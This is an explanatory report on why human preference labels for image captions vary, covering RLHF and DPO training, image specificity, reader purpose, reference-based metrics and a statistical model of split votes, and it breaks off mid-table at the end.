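# Annotator Reliability and Label Variance in Human Preference Data for Image Captioning

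## How human judgments of captions become a training signal

Image captioning is the task of describing a picture in words. Most captioning models today are vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. Developers train these models partly on human judgments. An annotator, a person who judges captions for a dataset, looks at an image with two captions and picks the better one. Thousands of these choices then influence how the model writes. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a scoring model trained on these choices as the standard design for vision-language models. It also notes that the judgments are expensive to collect and conflict with each other.

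Some of the disagreement is carelessness. But a picture also has many correct descriptions, and careful people can want different ones. Take a photograph of a covered market alley, with two captions:

- A: "People are shopping at the stalls of a covered market."
- B: "Sunlight falls through a skylight into a covered alley."

Both captions are accurate. An annotator who wants to know what is happening in the photograph will probably choose A, while one who cares about how it looks may well choose B. Neither is mistaken, but their choices train the model toward different kinds of captions.

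### From a photograph to a preference pair

Human judgments of captions usually become a training signal through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the procedure into three steps: train a model to follow user requests, collect human preferences and fit a second model to them, then optimize the first model against the second. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen et al., 2023) extended the procedure from text models to vision-language models.

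Sun and colleagues started from a model they had already fine-tuned on example conversations about images, and sampled responses from it for annotators to compare. A language model draws each next word at random from a probability distribution, so repeated runs on the same image and prompt produce different text. For the market photograph, the prompt might be "Describe this image", and captions A and B would be two sampled responses. A preference pair consists of two captions for the same image and a label showing which one an annotator preferred. They collected 10,000 preferences for $3,000, or about 30 cents each.

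Their annotators were instructed to first say which response contained fewer hallucinations, meaning statements that the image does not support, such as a mention of a fruit seller who is not there or of three lamps where the photograph shows two. They chose the more helpful response only when the two tied on hallucinations. In the market example, neither caption contains a hallucination, so the choice depends on which is more helpful, and the photograph cannot determine that.

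The resulting record holds only the image, the prompt, the two captions and the index of the winner. It omits the annotator's reason and how close the choice was. It usually omits disagreement between annotators too. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) points out that major public preference datasets either rely on a single annotator or merge several labels into one. Lambert cautions that "chosen", the field's usual name for the winning response, means only that it was better than the alternative shown, since both responses can be correct or both wrong.

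### One score per caption

The next step is to train a reward model, a model that gives any caption a score. Sun and colleagues built theirs on the same architecture as the vision-language model, with a final layer that outputs a single number for the whole response. Annotators never supplied such numbers, though. The scores have to come from the choices alone, and that takes a rule connecting the two. Most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

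P(A preferred) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r(A) - r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two captions. When the scores are equal, the predicted probability that an annotator prefers A is one half, and it approaches 1 as r(A) - r(B) grows. If the reward model scores A at 1.4 and B at 1.0, the difference is 0.4, exp(-0.4) is about 0.67, and the predicted probability is 1/1.67, or about 0.60.

Training compares this prediction with what the annotator did. The cross-entropy loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the actual choice:

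loss = -log P(chosen caption preferred)

The loss is about 0.51 if the annotator chose A and about 0.91 if the annotator chose B. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the average loss over the dataset. An unexpected vote moves the scores further than an expected one. In this example, the gradient of the loss with respect to the score gap has a magnitude of 0.60 for a B vote and 0.40 for an A vote.

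The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both does not change the result, and the zero point can differ from one prompt to the next. Li and colleagues conclude that a score of 0.8 has no stable meaning across prompts.

The model rests on a strong assumption. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states it formally as the existence of a single reward function whose score differences give the choice probabilities for every prompt and every pair. For captions, this means that one score per caption explains everyone's choices. The formula has no term for the annotator, so if one annotator always prefers captions about light and another always prefers captions about activity, the model treats their disagreement as noise around the same scores.

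The assumption also constrains how choices fit together. Suppose there is a third caption, C, about the tiled floor. If annotators prefer A to B 60% of the time, and B to C 60% of the time, the score gaps add up to about 0.8, so under the assumption they must prefer A to C about 69% of the time. Real preferences can violate this. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* lists cycles among the known violations, in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A because a different attribute decides each comparison. Lambert defends the formula as an approximation that often works well. But according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), when annotators want different things, pooling their comparisons does not recover a neutral "human preference", and the meaning of the resulting score depends partly on the sampling and the loss.

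### From the score to the caption model

The last step trains the policy, the model that writes captions. The policy writes captions for images, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the policy more likely to produce high-scoring captions. Annotators take no part in this loop, so their judgments affect the policy only through the reward model.

With reward as the only goal, the policy could drift toward strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty:

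objective = average reward - β × (divergence from the starting model)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text like its training data, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-reward answers. Collapse is a particular problem for captions because an image like the market alley has more than one good description, and the policy could stop producing some of them.

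Large developers use this procedure on images as well as text. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes how Apple collected image-text preference data, trained a reward model on it, and then updated all of the policy's parameters, including those that process images.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does without the separate reward model. It starts from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution. The best policy takes the starting model's probability for each caption, multiplies it by exp(reward/β), and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Turned around, this means that a caption's reward equals β times the logarithm of its new probability over its old one, plus a constant shared by all captions for that image and prompt. Since Bradley-Terry needs only differences, the constant cancels:

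r(A) - r(B) = β log(π(A)/π₀(A)) - β log(π(B)/π₀(B))

π is the policy's probability for a caption and π₀ is the starting model's. Substituting this gap into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that developers can minimize by training the policy without a reinforcement learning loop. With β at 0.1, a gap of 0.4 between the market captions requires the ratio of A's probability to B's to grow about 55-fold.

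*RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao et al., 2023) applied a variant of DPO to a vision-language model. The method saves considerable computation but keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption, so each caption still has one score, now implicit in the policy's probabilities.

### Why captions have no answer key

If two people disagree about 17 × 24, at least one of them is wrong, because the only correct answer is 408. A program can check such answers, and developers use this in training. Apple's report describes using rule-based answer checking as the reward for mathematics prompts, in place of the reward model used for other prompts.

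This kind of check only partly works for captions. An annotator can look at the photograph to see whether it has a skylight and reject a caption that gets this wrong, but this isn't enough to rank two true captions. *CapRL++* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes captioning as inherently open-ended because many different captions can accurately describe a single image.

One method tries to build an answer key for captions. A language model that cannot see the image reads the caption and answers multiple-choice questions about the image, and its accuracy is the main part of the caption's reward. Compact models trained this way match some much larger ones at long, detailed description. For the two short captions of the market alley, however, the higher score depends on which questions are asked. A question about what the people are doing favors A, while one about where the light comes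 from favors B, so a person or a model still has to decide which questions matter.

### Label variance, reliability and validity

The choice probability, p, is the probability that an annotator drawn at random from the pool prefers caption A to caption B. If 60 out of 100 possible annotators would choose A, p is 0.6. A single label is one draw from that pool. With 1 standing for A and 0 for B, the label has mean p, and its variance is

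p(1 - p)² + (1 - p)p² = p(1 - p)

This label variance reaches its maximum of 0.25 when annotators split evenly. It is 0.24 for the market captions and about 0.05 for a pair on which 95% of annotators agree. A dataset with one label per pair doesn't show this difference, since a 1 from a near-unanimous pair looks the same as a 1 from the market pair.

Reliability is the extent to which another annotator, or the same annotator on another day, would give the same label. Validity is whether the label measures what the task's designers want it to measure. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, take both terms from the social sciences, where "reliable" roughly means repeatable and "valid" roughly means correct.

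Two pools of annotators can split their labels in the same proportions but differ in how often each annotator repeats their own label. In one hypothetical pool, 60% of annotators always choose caption A and the rest always choose B. In another, every annotator chooses A with a probability of 0.6. Both pools have a choice probability of 0.6 and a label variance of 0.24. If the same people were asked again a month later, annotators in the first pool would all repeat their labels, while those in the second would do so only 52% of the time. The variance in the first pool comes entirely from annotator heterogeneity, which means stable differences between annotators in what they want from a caption.

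Reliable labels can still be invalid. Harvey and colleagues warn that annotators may agree with one another while all misreading the concept in the same way. If every annotator picked the longer caption, the labels would be perfectly reproducible, but they would measure length. Disagreement doesn't prove that labels are invalid either, because annotators may be divided where the public is. Harvey and colleagues want annotation to begin, as other measurement does, with an explicit definition of the concept. Asking for the "better caption" without specifying a reader or purpose skips that step, which makes it hard to say what a valid label for the market alley would be.

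### Where the variance comes in

*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of annotator disagreement in language tasks, groups the sources of disagreement into the data, the annotators and the task. The same division works for captions.

Disagreement between annotators can start with the image and its captions. Two captions of a busy scene can describe different things, as in the market alley example. Longer captions are also harder to compare because each may have its own strengths and errors. Yu and colleagues report that annotators usually cannot agree on an overall ranking of such responses.

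Annotators contribute both heterogeneity and judgment errors, which are labels they would withdraw after looking more carefully. How developers should handle disagreement depends heavily on the balance between the two. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* cites an analysis of two text preference datasets in which over 30% of examples contained disagreement, and fewer than a quarter of those cases were due purely to error. The proportions may not carry over to captions, but they make it risky to treat every minority vote as a mistake. Annotators can also be inconsistent with themselves. Xu and Jurgens cite a study of four language tasks in which people gave inconsistent responses around 25% of the time.

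The task includes the instructions, the interface and the form of the answer. Harvey and colleagues distinguish ambiguity in the instructions from ambiguity in the data, since better instructions can fix only the former. Features that save time can also affect the labels. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a vision-language model from ByteDance, describes using existing reward models to rank responses in advance as initial guidance for human annotators. Annotators who start from the same suggestion may agree more often without judging any better.

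These sources also interact. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) analyzed a dataset in which annotators judged how one sentence relates to another, and separated the effects of item difficulty, each annotator's stable tendencies, and the interaction between the two. Ambiguous items explained only part of the disagreement. Annotators' own tendencies and consistent patterns in who agreed with whom also contributed substantially. In the market example, a new instruction could reveal such an interaction. If annotators were told that the caption is for a blind visitor looking for somewhere to shop, many of those who liked the skylight would probably switch to A.

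## Why one image has several valid captions

*Image Specificity* (Jas and Parikh, 2015) compares a photograph of a market alley with one of people queuing for a train. People described the queue in much the same way. For the alley, some mentioned the sunbeam, others the alleyway itself, and others the people walking or selling things.

Caption writers differ in how much detail they give, how they read an unclear scene, what they think the caption is for, and in their language and culture.

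### What people choose to mention

The first noun in a caption is a rough sign of what the writer found most important. In *Describing Images Fast and Slow*, Takmaz, Pezzelle and Fernández (2024) counted the different first nouns in spoken Dutch descriptions of 307 photographs, each described by about 15 speakers. For some photographs, every speaker used the same first noun, while for one they used 13 different nouns. The average was 6.45 different first nouns per photograph.

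One of their photographs shows a crowded pier. Some speakers began with the pier, one with a busy street full of restaurants, and another with the entrance to an aquarium. All of these descriptions can be true of the same place. The count somewhat overstates the differences because it treats synonyms as different nouns.

The average delay before speaking also varied by photograph, from 1.69 to 7.07 seconds, and the photograph with the longest delay had the most varied first nouns.

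### Measuring image specificity

Jas and Parikh measured this variation across whole descriptions. They define image specificity as the average similarity of the descriptions that different people write for the same image. With N descriptions there are N(N - 1)/2 pairs, and if M judges rate every pair, the formula is

specificity = (sum of all similarity ratings) / (M × N(N - 1)/2)

Jas and Parikh collected five descriptions for each of 888 photographs, each from a different online worker. Three judges rated each of the ten pairs of descriptions from 1 (very different) to 10 (very similar), which gave 30 ratings per photograph. The judges saw only the sentences and did not know that both described the same image. Jas and Parikh then rescaled the ratings to between 0 and 1.

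Specificity ranged from 0.11 to 0.93. An image of a snow-covered mountain scored 0.89, since all five writers described little beyond the mountain and its snow. An image of children playing racing games in an arcade scored 0.59. An image of a house with a porch scored 0.37; one writer mentioned the railing, another the very green grass, and a third the colors of the house.

The judges largely agreed about which images had similar descriptions. The average rank correlation between one judge's scores and those of the other two was 0.72. Jas and Parikh then collected five new descriptions for 222 of the photographs. Scores based on the new descriptions correlated with the old scores at only 0.54, although judges rating the same descriptions of these photographs agreed at 0.76. Much of the instability in the scores therefore came from which five people wrote the descriptions, and Jas and Parikh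 concluded that a good estimate needs more than five descriptions.

Photographs of people tended to be specific, while those of generic buildings and blue skies did not. Images were slightly more specific when they had larger objects (a correlation of 0.16 with median object size) or contained objects that people usually mention when they are present (0.31, calculated across types of object). Sentence length was not correlated with specificity (-0.02). These relationships are weak, and a model that predicted specificity from the photograph alone reached a correlation of only 0.20 to 0.25.

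Different patterns of agreement can also produce the same average. Suppose three people describe the shopping in the market alley and two describe the light. The four pairs of descriptions that share a topic might each score 0.8, and the other six might each score 0.1. The specificity is (4 × 0.8 + 6 × 0.1)/10 = 0.38. An image whose ten pairs all score 0.38 has the same specificity, although its writers do not fall into two groups.

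### Unclear scenes and wrong captions

Some descriptions of a low-specificity image may be wrong. The photograph that scored 0.11 shows the inside of a large building. Two writers called it an airport and another called it a bowling rink, so at least one of them was wrong.

Caption writers often have to guess at something the image doesn't settle. Berger and Ponti (2024) report in *Cross-Lingual and Cross-Cultural Variation in Image Descriptions* that the instructions for Crossmodal-3600, a multilingual caption dataset, let writers make reasonable assumptions that nothing in the image contradicted. For example, both "families" and "people" were acceptable for a group that seemed to mix adults and children. Under this rule, two captions can interpret a scene differently and both be valid, but a caption that contradicts the image is wrong.

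Other faults depend more on the reader. Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel (2024), in *Context-Aware Image Descriptions for Web Accessibility*, checked machine-written descriptions for inaccuracy, subjectivity and irrelevance. A sentence was inaccurate if it mentioned four shoes when the image showed three, and subjective if it said that cups were "tastefully" arranged. It was irrelevant if it gave the color of a floor lamp in the background on a website that sells dresses, though the same sentence would be useful on a page selling lamps.

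Some images support several readings however carefully people look. Wang, Bylinskii and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Quantifying Ambiguities in Artistic Images*, studied 150 computer-generated artworks, from clearly recognizable to fully abstract. Online workers saw each image for either half a second or three seconds and then described it, which gave about 20 usable descriptions per image at each duration. The researchers kept only the nouns, grouped synonyms, and calculated the Shannon entropy of what remained:

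H = -Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of nouns in group i. Entropy is zero if everyone uses the same noun and grows as the nouns become more varied. An image of a white cat had an entropy of 1.80 bits after three seconds, equivalent to about 3.5 equally common nouns. Another image reminded viewers of a shell, a robotic swan, a giant snail or a sea urchin. Its entropy was 5.45 bits, equivalent to about 44 equally common nouns.

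Viewers did not always agree more when they had more time. For some images, they agreed on a first impression, such as a buffalo or a dog, but disagreed when they had three seconds to look.

Entropy does not show why the nouns vary. In Wang and colleagues' example, the nouns "horse" and "chair" could both appear because viewers are unsure which one they are seeing, because the image shows a chair shaped like a horse, or because it shows a horse standing next to a chair. Viewers are uncertain about what the image shows only in the first case.

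### How much detail to give

"A market" is a valid caption for the image of the alley, and so is a paragraph that lists the stalls, the lamps and the floor tiles. *When More Words Say Less* (Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss, January 2026) separated caption length from informativeness, although longer captions usually seem more informative.

One study compared four descriptions of each of 5,000 photographs from COCO, a widely used dataset with about five human captions per image. The first was an original human caption. A language model produced the other three: a "verbose" version that padded this caption with extra words, a "composite" that merged all five human captions, and a description written directly from the photograph. For one photograph, the original caption said that three girls were playing a video game. The verbose version said the same at greater length, while the composite added that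 the girls were sitting side by side and using a Nintendo Wii.

Kapur and colleagues call a description specific if it distinguishes its own image from many others. This differs from image specificity, which is a property of the image. To measure a description's specificity, they used CLIPScore, an automatic score of how well a text fits an image, to compare the description with all 5,000 photographs and noted where the photograph it described ranked.

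| Description | Mean rank of the right image (lower is more specific) |
|---|---|
| Model's own description | 7.9 |
| Composite of five human captions | 12.2 |
| One human caption | 26.8 |
| Verbose version of that caption | 34.2 |

The order stayed the same when the researchers compared descriptions of similar length. When they changed one detail in each of 37 composites so that it contradicted the photograph, the mean rank worsened from 17 to 31.

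Kapur and colleagues also asked 30 people to make 30 choices each, picking the description they would want if they could not see the image. Participants preferred composites to verbose descriptions of matched length (p < 0.001) and to the original captions (p = 0.01). Because annotators often use length as a shortcut, the instructions warned participants that a long description may contain less information than a short one. The result may not carry over to annotators who get no such warning.

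How a developer asks for a shorter caption also affects how specific it is. Asking the model to be as concise as possible made its descriptions slightly more specific. Descriptions written under a 200-character limit were less specific than the concise ones, even at equal length.

A specific caption can still be unhelpful. The measure rewards any detail that sets the image apart, even a red roof in the background that doesn't interest the reader. Readers also want different amounts of detail at different times. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026), a diary study with blind and low-vision people, one participant wanted to know how big a mug's handle was compared with its body. Many others did not want to spend time on follow-up questions about less important things.

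### What the caption is for

Much of the evidence about purpose comes from blind and low-vision readers, who often rely on a caption in place of the image. For *Person, Shoes, Tree. Is the Person Naked?*, Stangl, Morris and Gurari (2020) interviewed 28 of these readers about images from seven kinds of source, including news, shopping and dating sites. The readers wanted different things from a description depending on the source.

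A second interview study, *Going Beyond One-Size-Fits-All Image Descriptions* (Stangl, Verma and colleagues, 2021), also considered the reader's goal. Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel recount one example from it, an image of a bazaar. Readers wanted to know about the bazaar when they imagined the image in a news story, but wanted details of the shirts on sale when they imagined it on a shopping site.

The best description of an image can change from page to page, even on a single website. *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility* (Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an image of a park with a gazebo in the center and a sculpture in the foreground. A detailed description of the gazebo works well in a Wikipedia article about gazebos but is of little use in one about sculpture.

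To test this, they placed each of 18 images in three different Wikipedia articles and asked people to describe the images there, with no guidance on what to include. Sixteen blind and low-vision participants then rated 68 of the descriptions, with four ratings for each. A description's relevance to the article predicted its overall rating about as strongly as how easily a reader could imagine the picture, with coefficients of 0.44 for relevance and 0.42 for imaginability. This suggests that the article affected how participants judged the descriptions.

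These participants also tended to rate longer descriptions more highly, while sighted participants did not, possibly because people who write more usually add information. In the data from Kapur and colleagues, longer captions were more specific when people wrote them, but not when a model did.

Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel built a browser extension that gives a vision-language model relevant text from the page around an image. Twelve blind and low-vision participants compared its descriptions with ones based on the image alone, without knowing which was which. They preferred the page-aware descriptions 76% of the time across six images. Part of the advantage came from names, such as that of the singer Billie Eilish, where the image-only description had only "a woman". The 76% therefore doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing more relevant content.

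Seeing the same page did not settle every disagreement either. When all twelve saw a sofa on the same shopping page, ten preferred the description that focused on the sofa. The other two preferred the description of the whole room, and one explained that it helped in judging how the sofa would go with other furniture.

### Language and culture

Berger and Ponti compared captions in 31 languages for the 3,600 images in Crossmodal-3600. For each kind of object, they calculated the share of captions that mentioned it when it was in the image. One photograph shows performers in Balinese costume. Both Indonesian captions called them dancers, but only one of the three Dutch captions did. The other two mentioned people or just the costume.

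Some priorities were common to all the languages. Captions mentioned animals 69% of the time and people 66%, but jewelry only 7%. The languages differed most in how often captions mentioned the sky, followed by plants and mountains. Captions in languages from nearby places or the same family tended to mention similar things, though the correlations were weak (0.34 and 0.26).

The dataset had only two writers per language, so what looks like a national habit could be one person's preference. To compare English and Japanese more closely, Berger and Ponti used COCO and a Japanese dataset for which about 2,100 people wrote new captions for the same images. Japanese captions mentioned clothing about twice as often as English ones, and English captions mentioned buildings about 1.4 times as often as Japanese ones.

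Culture may not explain all of this, because the two groups had different instructions. The English writers had to cover all the important parts of the scene and leave out unimportant details, while the Japanese writers had to write one sentence about what was visible. An English writer might well have left out a shirt that a Japanese writer was free to mention.

### What reference captions leave out

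Before preference-trained reward models became common, researchers mostly scored captions with reference-based metrics, which compare a new caption with references, the captions people have written for the same image. One of the best-known metrics, CIDEr (Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh, 2014), measures how close a caption comes to what most people would write.

CIDEr first reduces words to their stems and splits each caption into phrases of one to four words. Each phrase gets a weight that rises with its frequency in the caption and falls with the number of images whose references contain it. A word that appears in the references for every image gets a weight of zero. For each phrase length n, the score is the average similarity between the new caption c and its m references:

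CIDErₙ(c) = (1/m) × Σ cos(g(c), g(sⱼ))

The function g turns a caption into its list of weights, sⱼ is the j-th reference, and cos is the cosine similarity. The cosine similarity is 1 when two lists are proportional and 0 when they share no weighted phrases. The final score is the average of the results for the four phrase lengths.

Vedantam and colleagues argue that five reference captions are too few to show how most people would describe an image. They collected 50 for each image in two test datasets and found that most metrics matched human judgments better with more references. COCO's developers responded by collecting 40 references for each of 5,000 test images. But large datasets still most often have only one reference per image, according to *CIDEr-R* (2021), which adapts the CIDEr metric for such datasets.

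If one person in ten would mention the skylight in the market alley, the chance that none of five references mentions it is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. With 50 references, it falls to about 0.5%. Merging references does not recover details that every writer left out. This may be partly why the model's own descriptions were more specific than the composites in the study by Kapur and colleagues.

More references do not fully solve the problem, because CIDEr averages across them. An accurate caption about the skylight would still resemble only about a tenth of the references and would score poorly. Vedantam and colleagues acknowledge that the most typical caption is often not the one people like best.

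Metrics that use no references have a different weakness. Kreiss and colleagues point out that a metric given only an image and a caption must give the gazebo description the same score in both articles. References can reflect the difference if the people writing them can see the article.

Jas and Parikh suggest that a metric could penalize a caption less for departing from the references when the image is ambiguous. That would require a good estimate of each image's specificity, and their results suggest that five descriptions are too few to provide one.

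## How several valid captions raise the variance of preference labels

Two correct captions of the same image usually differ in several ways. In the market example, caption A describes the activity and caption B describes the light. Annotators weigh these advantages differently. A small statistical model shows how much disagreement this produces and how it differs from disagreement caused by carelessness.

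### A model of a single vote

Suppose that each caption has a score on each of several qualities, and let d be the list of differences between A and B. With two qualities, activity and appearance, d = (1, -0.8) means that A is 1 unit better on activity and 0.8 units worse on appearance. Each annotator has a list of weights, w, for how much each quality matters to them. An annotator's preference for A is then

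w·d + e = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + e

and the annotator chooses A if the total is above zero. The last term, e, is judgment error. It covers whatever makes the same person judge the same pair differently on another occasion, such as an overlooked lamp or a lapse of attention.

The model assumes that weights follow a normal distribution across the pool, with mean m and covariance matrix S. The matrix records how much each weight varies between annotators and whether two weights tend to rise and fall together. Judgment error is also normal, with mean zero and variance s², and is independent from vote to vote. A sum of normal variables is itself normal, so for an annotator drawn at random the total has mean m·d and variance dᵀSd + s². The choice probability is the chance that the total is above zero:

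p = P(A preferred) = Φ(m·d / √(dᵀSd + s²))

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. It is 1/2 when z is 0 and approaches 1 as z grows.

The numerator, m·d, is the average annotator's preference for A. Any quality on which B is better subtracts from it. The term dᵀSd measures how far annotators differ in their preference for A because their weights differ. For two qualities it equals

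S₁₁d₁² + S₂₂d₂² + 2S₁₂d₁d₂

The first two terms square the differences, so an advantage for B adds as much to the spread between annotators as an equal advantage for A. The third term matters if the weights are correlated. If people who care a lot about activity tend to care little about appearance, S₁₂ is negative, and the spread grows for any pair in which one caption is better on activity and the other is better on appearance.

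This is a version of the random utility model, the usual starting point for analyzing choices. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives each annotator a separate utility for every response and adds noise from a Gumbel distribution, which yields the Bradley-Terry formula for each annotator. Normal noise gives a very similar curve and is easier to work with, because the variance between annotators and the error variance within them add under the square root. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) also uses the special case of weighted sums, with weights that vary across people, to study what can be inferred from pooled choices.

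### A clear advantage and a trade-off

The following numbers are illustrative and don't come from a dataset. Let m = (1, 1), so that the two qualities matter equally on average. Let S be 0.25 times the identity matrix, so that the two weights vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. Let s = 0.5. With these values, a side effect of using the normal distribution is that about 2% of annotators have a negative weight on any given quality, meaning they prefer less of it.

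First, compare caption A with "A covered market alley", which conveys the look of the place about as well but leaves out the shopping. Here d = (1, 0). The average preference is 1, the variance between annotators is 0.25 and the error variance is 0.25:

p = Φ(1/√0.50) = Φ(1.41) ≈ 0.92

The label variance is 0.92 × 0.08, or about 0.07.

Now compare A with B, where d = (1, -0.8). The average preference falls to 1 - 0.8 = 0.2, and the variance between annotators rises to 0.25 × (1 + 0.64) = 0.41:

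p = Φ(0.2/√0.66) = Φ(0.25) ≈ 0.60

The label variance is about 0.24. The annotators are the same people and are just as careful as before. Only the captions have changed.

Label variance also fixes how often two annotators agree. Two people drawn at random both choose A with probability p² and both choose B with probability (1 - p)², so

agreement = p² + (1 - p)² = 1 - 2p(1 - p)

Agreement is therefore 1 minus twice the label variance. It is 86% for the clear advantage and 52% for the trade-off, just above the 50% expected from random labels.

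Most of the change in p comes from the lower average preference. If the average had dropped to 0.2 while the variances stayed the same, p would have been 0.61. If only the variance between annotators had risen, p would still have been 0.89. Opposing advantages cannot split a vote by themselves, because annotators who all had the same weights and made no errors would all choose A, however small its lead. The trade-off brings the average close to zero, where ordinary differences between annotators are enough to change which caption they choose.

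If A were 1 unit better on both qualities, p would be 0.99. Whether votes split therefore depends on how the advantages are distributed between the captions. Correct captions of a busy scene often have different advantages, because someone who writes about the skylight has fewer words left for the shoppers.

Under this model, image specificity should also affect votes. Two true captions of an alley can easily each be better on a different quality, which can split the vote. Captions of a snow-covered mountain, if both are true, are more likely to be almost the same. This makes d small on every quality, and the vote can then split because annotators have little difference to judge.

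### Three causes of a split vote

Annotators can disagree because they want different things, the captions are nearly equal, or some of them misjudge a difference that matters. Research on language annotation long treated disagreement mainly as measurement error. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes a shift toward accepting that disagreement can also come from ambiguous meaning, personal interpretation or different values.

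All three causes can produce the same choice probability. In the table, s = 0.5 is the error that remains when annotators look carefully, and s = 4 is the error when they rush through two very long captions. The other values are the same as before. For repeat votes, we assume that annotators do not remember their earlier answer.

| Cause of the split | d | s | p | Same annotator gives the same answer twice | p after a careful second look |
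|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator heterogeneity | (1, -0.8) | 0.5 | 0.60 | 72% | 0.60 |
| Near-equal captions | (0.125, 0) | 0.5 | 0.60 | 52% | 0.60 |
| Judgment error | (1, 0) | 4 | 0.60 | 52% | 0.92 |

With one vote per pair, these cases look identical, because p alone determines how often each label occurs. More votes from new annotators would improve the estimate of p but still not distinguish the cases. A thousand votes would show that about 60% of the pool chooses A, but not why.

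Asking the same annotators again separates heterogeneity from the other two causes, since they repeat their answer 72% of the time when heterogeneity is the cause and only 52% of the time when it is one of the others.

Real annotators may remember their earlier choice, so it can be better to show them a different pair with the same trade-off. Someone who preferred the caption about the skylight to the one about the shoppers might, for a photograph of a restaurant, choose the caption about the evening light over the one about the diners. Finding such patterns requires a record of who cast each vote and some assumptions about which pairs are alike. With these, even a dataset with one vote per pair can reveal stable preferences across many pairs, though it cannot explain the vote on any particular pair.

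To tell near-equal captions from judgment error, annotators need to compare the captions again more carefully. If they had missed a real difference, most would switch to A and p would rise to 0.92, but they would remain split if the captions were near-equal and they had already looked carefully.

Without error, annotators would also choose differently on the two pairs with p = 0.60 and s = 0.5. For the near-equal pair, 98% would choose A, because almost everyone gives activity a positive weight and A is very slightly better on it. For the trade-off, 62% would choose A and 38% would choose B. Majority voting discards the votes for B in both cases, even though most of them reflect a lasting preference for B in the trade-off and few do in the near-equal pair.

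### Two correct captions or one wrong one

PASCAL-50S, the photograph dataset that Vedantam and colleagues built while developing CIDEr, allows a partial test of this account. It has 1,000 caption pairs in which two people correctly described the same image, and 1,000 in which one caption belongs to another image picked at random. Another 2,000 pairs include machine-written captions.

Each pair has 48 votes, each recording which of the two sentences was more similar to a reference caption, so these are not ordinary preferences. Annotators saw the pair and the reference, but no image. Vedantam and colleagues used 48 references per pair and took the majority of three judgments for each. Some later papers describe the task differently. For example, *Positive-Augmented Contrastive Learning for Image and Video Captioning Evaluation* (Sarto, Barraco and colleagues, 2023) describes the votes as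 choices of the sentence that best describes the image.

In the model's terms, each reference supplies its own weights. A reference about a sunbeam favors the caption about light, and one about shoppers favors the caption about shopping. Variation between the votes therefore partly reflects differences between the people who wrote the references. This variation may understate how much people differ, because the instructions asked writers for descriptions that others were also likely to give. *Vision Language Model-based Caption Evaluation Method Leveraging Visual Context Extraction* (2024) points out that similarity to a reference is also an imperfect guide to quality.

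Most papers that use PASCAL-50S report how often an automatic metric picks the majority's choice. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. With all 48 references, CIDEr matched the majority on 99.7% of pairs with one wrong caption and 71.8% of pairs with two correct ones. Newer metrics have a similar gap. The best version of the metric by Sarto and colleagues scored 99.6% and 67.7%. *Polos* (2024), a metric trained on human feedback, reached 70.0% on pairs with two correct captions.

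A metric can score low because the votes were close or because it missed something on which people agreed, so its accuracy does not measure human agreement. *CLAIR* (2023), which uses a language model to compare captions with references, illustrates the second problem, since its model often cannot determine from the text alone which of two correct captions is better. The scoring rule also hides how close the votes were. If the votes on a pair split 24 to 24, researchers pick the "correct" answer at random, so no metric can be right on such pairs more than half the time on average.

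*Towards Unique and Informative Captioning of Images* (2020) criticizes majority accuracy for this reason. It also reports the correlation between a metric's score gap and the average vote, which distinguishes narrow majorities from large ones.

Vedantam and colleagues ran one test of the votes themselves, splitting the references in half and checking whether the two sets of 24 votes produced the same winner. They did so 90% of the time for PASCAL-50S as a whole and 83% of the time for ABSTRACT-50S, a companion dataset of clip-art scenes. CIDEr did almost as well on ABSTRACT-50S, at 82%.

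The ABSTRACT-50S result gives a rough estimate of agreement on correct captions, since half of its 400 pairs have two correct captions and the other half include a wrong one. If the two sets of votes always agreed when one caption was wrong, they must have agreed on only 66% of the pairs with two correct captions. If they agreed on 96% of the pairs with a wrong caption, as CIDEr did with the majority, the figure for two correct captions rises to 70%. Either way, many of the votes must have been close. If all the pairs with two correct captions were equally close, 66% agreement between the majorities of two sets of 24 votes would mean that each vote went to the favorite with a probability of only about 0.58.

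The wrong captions in these datasets were easy to spot because they described a different scene. Subtler mistakes are easier to misjudge. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate of roughly 92% human agreement on captions in which a single noun phrase might be wrong, such as "motorcycle" for "bicycle". People in that task judged one caption at a time.

### What changes when the question changes

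Vedantam and colleagues collected a second set of votes on the same PASCAL-50S pairs, with 11 votes per pair. This time annotators saw the image and both captions and picked the better description. Hessel and colleagues originally used this set by mistake and later published results for both sets. The table shows how often, in percent, each of four simple or automatic rules matched the majority vote. RefCLIPScore is a version of CLIPScore that also uses reference captions.

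| Rule | Two correct: closer to the reference | Two correct: better for the image | One wrong: closer to the reference | One wrong: better for the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the longer caption | 51.7 | 65.4 | 52.3 | 52.4 |
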